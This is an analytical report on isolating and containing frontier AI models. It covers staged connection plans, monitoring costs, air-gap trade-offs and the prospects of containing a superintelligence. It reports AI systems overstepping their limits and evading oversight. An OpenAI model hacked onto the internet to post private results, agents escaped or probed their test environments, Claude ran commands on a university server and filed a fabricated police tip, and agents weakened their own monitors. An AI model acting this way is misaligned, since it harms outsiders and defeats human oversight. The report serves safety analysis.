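| Someone copied the weights | Nothing that would recall the copy |

Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model and later returned it to internal use with better safeguards, but this could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the results.

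A developer who may need to restore an earlier version should save the weights, the agent's memory and the site's settings before each change in access, and store these copies where the agent can't reach them.

### Connecting in stages

Expanding access gradually makes sense because some losses are permanent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security. It also introduced alignment tests that Astra-based models had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use.

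Suppose a company has an isolated agent that repairs software, and wants it to maintain a public project. The company could connect the agent in three stages.

| Stage | Test | Stop if the agent | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only data | Compare its work on live and stored bug reports, some with planted instructions | Follows a planted instruction or tries to send anything out | Close the inward link and restore the saved copy |
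| One service | Let it propose changes to one project, including for some impossible tasks | Uses a decoy password, contacts anyone else or misreports its work | Cancel its access and reverse its changes |
| Limited live access | Let it visit approved sites, at first in 100 runs a day | Takes any unsanctioned action against an outsider | Disconnect, replace passwords, warn those affected and return to the previous stage |

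In the first stage, bug reports arrive over a one-way link, so the agent receives current data from strangers but cannot reply. Staff read its proposed repairs on site. This tests how the agent responds to new and hostile inputs while keeping the effects of its responses inside the site.

In the second stage, the agent sends its proposals through a gateway, a separate computer that holds the project's password and accepts only one kind of request. A person approves each change before it takes effect. Staff must also check what the service itself can contact, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a permitted program. Some tasks are impossible by design, because agents in several of the 2026 incidents misbehaved when they could not succeed within the rules.

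In the third stage, some actions affect outsiders before anyone can review them, so staff need to be on duty whenever the agent is running. A hardware switch should cut the connection if the monitoring fails or nobody answers an alert within a set time, such as five minutes. The company should write down its stopping rules beforehand, because staff may otherwise let a run continue despite a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.

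The company can use the failure-rate calculation to set the pace of the last stage. After 30 days at 100 runs a day with no failures, it has 3,000 clean live runs and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. It can then double the daily number, and double it again after every further 30 clean days. Because the evidence grows along with the traffic, the bound never exceeds about one failure every five days. At this pace, the company would pass a million runs a day after 14 doublings, or about 14 months.

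A new version of the model would restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system. A company that replaces its model every few months would never reach a million runs a day under this rule. It would have to expand faster on weaker evidence, or keep limiting what a single run can do so that a failure stays small enough to repair.

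## What does isolation cost, and who thinks it worth the price?

Fully isolated AI facilities are still proposals, so nobody has records of what one costs to run. The published figures come from companies that tightened their isolation but stopped short of an air gap. Other costs can only be estimated, mostly from the rules in the SL5 draft.

The burden of isolation depends largely on what a developer disconnects. Since October 2026, OpenAI has kept its most advanced models off the live internet during training but has left its researchers connected to the machines. An air gap would cut off the researchers too, unless they worked inside it.

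| Cost | Air-gapped site | Offline world on a connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Work on site or in an office on the protected network | Work remotely |
| Patches and new code | People carry them in after review | Arrive over the network |
| Stored copy of the web | Needed for training agents | Needed for training agents |
| Monitoring | Needed against harm inside the site | Needed against escape as well |
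| Training across several sites | Very slow, perhaps infeasible | Possible over ordinary links |
| Products that use the live internet | Impossible unless a copy of the weights leaves | Possible once training is finished |

### Where would the researchers work?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed this problem with Fortune in October 2026. According to Clubic, he thinks cutting the servers off would practically mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they are. Developers increasingly choose sites by how soon they can get electricity, and few AI researchers are likely to live nearby.

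The SL5 draft allows the protected network to include an office in a city, so researchers could stay where they live. However, the company would have to build that office as a red zone and depend on a long-distance encrypted link, which may not withstand the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

Isolation is expensive because so many people are involved. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test its training environments. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted only a few tens of people to have access to the weights. The two figures are compatible, because many researchers can work without access to the weights, but the company would still have to vet thousands of people and find them desks in red zones.

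Supervising a red zone costs much less. Two authorised people must be present for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. That is a small team for a company with thousands of researchers, so the main staffing cost is probably the researchers' lost time.

### Slower experiments

Researchers would spend much of that time waiting. They often find a fault by changing a line of code, running it and changing it again, but the SL5 draft forbids this inside a weight enclave. An experiment that needed 20 corrections would take under three and a half hours at ten minutes each, but two weeks if each correction took half a working day to test and sign.

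The rule applies only to work inside the enclave, but that includes some safety research, such as studies of a model's internal activity. A company that adopted the draft could therefore slow down the researchers trying to find out whether its model was safe. It could reduce the delay by giving their code priority for approval. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments before other research.

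OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the move brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no monetary figure. A significant number of projects were still on hold when OpenAI published it. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, and paused again for 11 days after the September escape. These delays came mostly from investigating and rebuilding systems that were already in use. A company that designed its systems for isolation from the start might avoid many of them, but would still face the daily delays.

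Programmers also lose online tools when they work behind an air gap. This matters more as AI models write more of the code, because programmers without access to a model fall further behind. An AI company is better placed than most, since it can run its own models on the isolated network. But it then has to protect the weights of each additional model and monitor what that model does.

### Duplicate machines and separate sites

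An air gap can leave expensive chips idle. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips for research when research is busiest, and 10,000 to serve customers when demand is highest. If the two peaks come at different hours, the company might never need more than 15,000 chips at once. With an air gap between the two, neither side could borrow the other's spare chips, so the company would need 20,000, a third more.

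Training one model across several sites is harder still. The sites must exchange updates to the model, and a full update contains about as many numbers as the weights, so a link fast enough to carry frequent updates would also be fast enough for someone to steal the weights over it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates on encrypted disks once a day. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the sites' copies of the model would drift apart for 4,320 steps between exchanges. The company could avoid this by training at a single site, if it could get enough electricity there.

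RAND's design for inference data centres avoids most of these problems because the facilities only run finished models. The main drawback is probably that these models become outdated, since the facilities' fixed software makes it difficult to install better ones. That may be acceptable for a government that needs a dependable system for a few tasks, but it would be a serious disadvantage for a company whose customers expect a new model every few months.

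### A copy of the web

According to Engadget, OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". If so, working offline would sacrifice relatively little research. An offline copy of a billion web pages, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill 100 terabytes, a small amount for a large data centre. Applications take more work to copy than pages, because a copied online shop, for example, has to respond when an agent puts something in its basket. The copies also go out of date.

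An incomplete copy can be a security problem too. In September, OpenAI's model looked for a way out after finding that the stored pages lacked what it needed. Developers can reduce this risk by checking that every task can be solved offline, or by telling the model that it may give up.

The claim is about "most evaluation", so some tests may still need the live web. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations in October and moved others offline. Public evaluations let outsiders compare companies' models, which is harder if each company runs its own offline version. Some behaviour may appear only on the live internet, such as the attempt to deceive a software maintainer during AISI's tests.

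The cases that prompted Anthropic's decision show its benefit. In one, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific tool hosted by a university, then used a flaw in the tool to run commands on the university's server. In another, Claude submitted a police tip form with invented information, which the recipients' system flagged as spam. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. With an offline copy there would have been none, because nothing Claude did would have reached the university or the police.

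### Computing power for guards

Monitoring is one of the few costs with a published figure. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, although this varies considerably between tasks. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips running monitored agents would need roughly 20,000 more for monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions.

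Red-teaming adds to the cost. Clubic reports that OpenAI's attacking agents consumed hundreds of billions of tokens during the autumn pause. A single agent running at 50 tokens per second would need more than 60 years to use 100 billion. OpenAI says in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that it has also reserved "substantial compute" for continuous red-teaming.

An air gap would reduce the need to search for routes to the internet, but most of the monitoring cost would remain, because agents could still do harm inside the site.

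### The case for air-gapping the riskiest tests

Some security researchers think developers should accept the drawbacks of isolation for their most dangerous work. Pilling, of the security company Sophos, wants risky tests fully air-gapped. Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that engineers could plug in on site. The best reason for their position is that in 2026, the agents that reached outside systems used connections that developers had left in place, on purpose or by mistake.

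Hacking tests also suit an air gap better than most AI work. Developers often switch off safeguards for them, so the barrier matters more than usual. The software under attack can run alongside the model, and staff can load the necessary packages beforehand. A few engineers could travel to the site for a week-long test and then go home. Adler's objection is therefore much weaker for these tests than for a company's whole research programme.

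The anonymous OpenAI engineer rejects the idea that disconnecting models is simple. He says almost all his posts attract five to ten comments telling the company to unplug the models, and he thinks these comments show how little the public understands about training and testing. He says training needs many different resources and tools, and that the environments change constantly.

That is a good argument against an air gap around all research, but a weak one against a small air-gapped site for hacking tests. The difficulty with a small site is that these tests can need a lot of hardware. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a model large enough to be worth testing needs many chips. A company would have to set aside expensive machines or run fewer tests and perhaps learn less about what the model can do. It could still run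 an initial round behind the air gap and add capacity if the results were worrying.

### Why companies chose something less

OpenAI considers training without internet access the responsible choice, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* argues for being stricter in training than in ordinary use because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The company has kept remote access for its researchers, so it gets some of the benefit of isolation without moving them to the data centres.

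The weakness of this compromise is that every remaining connection needs protection. OpenAI has tried to design its network so that an attacker would have to get past at least two defences, and not just break into one workload or supporting service, to reach the internet or other internal networks. This standard is sensible but difficult to verify, because defences that look separate may share a flaw or a password. Artifactory was a shared service of this kind.

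Anthropic has also limited access and added automatic blocking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to The Tribune, Anthropic tested its blocking tools on the incidents reported in October, and they stopped all of them. Blocking is far less burdensome than an air gap and would let some live testing continue. But Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools would catch a new kind of escape.

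Both companies present their restrictions as temporary. Anthropic will keep its restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and OpenAI will keep its own until better safeguards justify wider access. Neither condition includes a number, such as a maximum failure rate, that would let an outsider judge when it had been met. Either company could therefore reconnect its models early under commercial pressure and still say it had kept its word.

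### Could containment hold against a superintelligence?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, of RAND, argue that physical limits could make safeguards reliable even against a superintelligence. For example, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave applies equally to a brilliant system and a simple one. Software defences are not reliable in this way, because a more capable attacker can find flaws that the designers missed.

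Vinge, Yudkowsky and other sceptics have long doubted that people could confine a system much more intelligent than themselves. The system needs only one route that its designers overlooked, and the designers can't be sure they have thought of every route. OpenAI's red team found a side channel between virtual machines in 2026, and a more capable system might find others. Physical limits also restrict only what they measure, so a link too slow to export the model's weights can still transmit a harmful plan.

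Supporters can reply that designers could narrow the channel to a few yes-or-no answers, but the owners of such a limited system would have a strong reason to loosen the restrictions. This is the main difficulty with relying on containment in the long run. Physical limits can protect strongly against theft of the weights and attacks over a network at almost any level of capability, but they cannot make a system's advice safe to follow, and advice is a large part of what people would want from a superintelligence.

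Containment could still be valuable for a limited period, as Babcock and colleagues intended. OpenAI treats security measures as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring and alignment. It also expects AI models to do most security work soon, so that its defences improve as fast as the models they contain. A physical limit doesn't need to keep improving. AI defenders may also share the attackers' faults. In October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring that was supposed to watch them.

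### Will competition wear isolation away?

A developer may believe that isolation works and still reject it to avoid falling behind its rivals. Suppose a company is three months ahead and isolation slows its research by 20%. In 15 months it would do 12 months' work and lose its lead. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to refuse heavy containment for this reason.

Adler doubts that the safety benefits justify the burden on a company that is the only one to isolate its data centres. If four companies posed equal risks to outsiders, one of them could remove at most a quarter of the total risk, but it would bear the whole burden of doing so. Its rivals might even use the time to overtake it with systems built with less care.

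The argument is weaker for theft, because a company that protects its weights keeps most of the benefit. A rival that steals a model avoids the cost of training one. The argument is also weaker after a public incident, when customers and governments may punish a company that carries on as before. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted internet access in autumn 2026, and OpenAI also accepted long pauses, so competition does not always prevent burdensome precautions. But both companies had just had serious incidents, and both chose measures much less burdensome than an air gap. It is too early to say whether they would accept the full burden or keep bearing it for years.

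### What company rules and laws require

OpenAI's published rules are more precise about monitoring than about isolation. Its monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The rules also set the 30-minute deadline for handling the most urgent alerts. The company requires "stronger" sandboxes for model-written code, with the strictest controls for Astra and for hacking-related work. It doesn't require an air gap in any of these cases.

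The laws that apply to leading developers require security in general terms, but not physical isolation. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. A company that promised an air gap in that framework would have to keep the promise until it published a revised version and explained the change.

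Other fields have stricter rules. After the worm at Davis-Besse, the NRC said that safety-related systems at nuclear plants must be isolated or have only outgoing communication. Lawmakers could not copy this rule for AI research as a whole, which needs a constant supply of incoming data and code, but they could apply it to a narrower activity, such as hacking tests with the safeguards switched off. Most research would be unaffected, and no developer would lose its lead by being the only one to comply, since the rule would apply to all of them.
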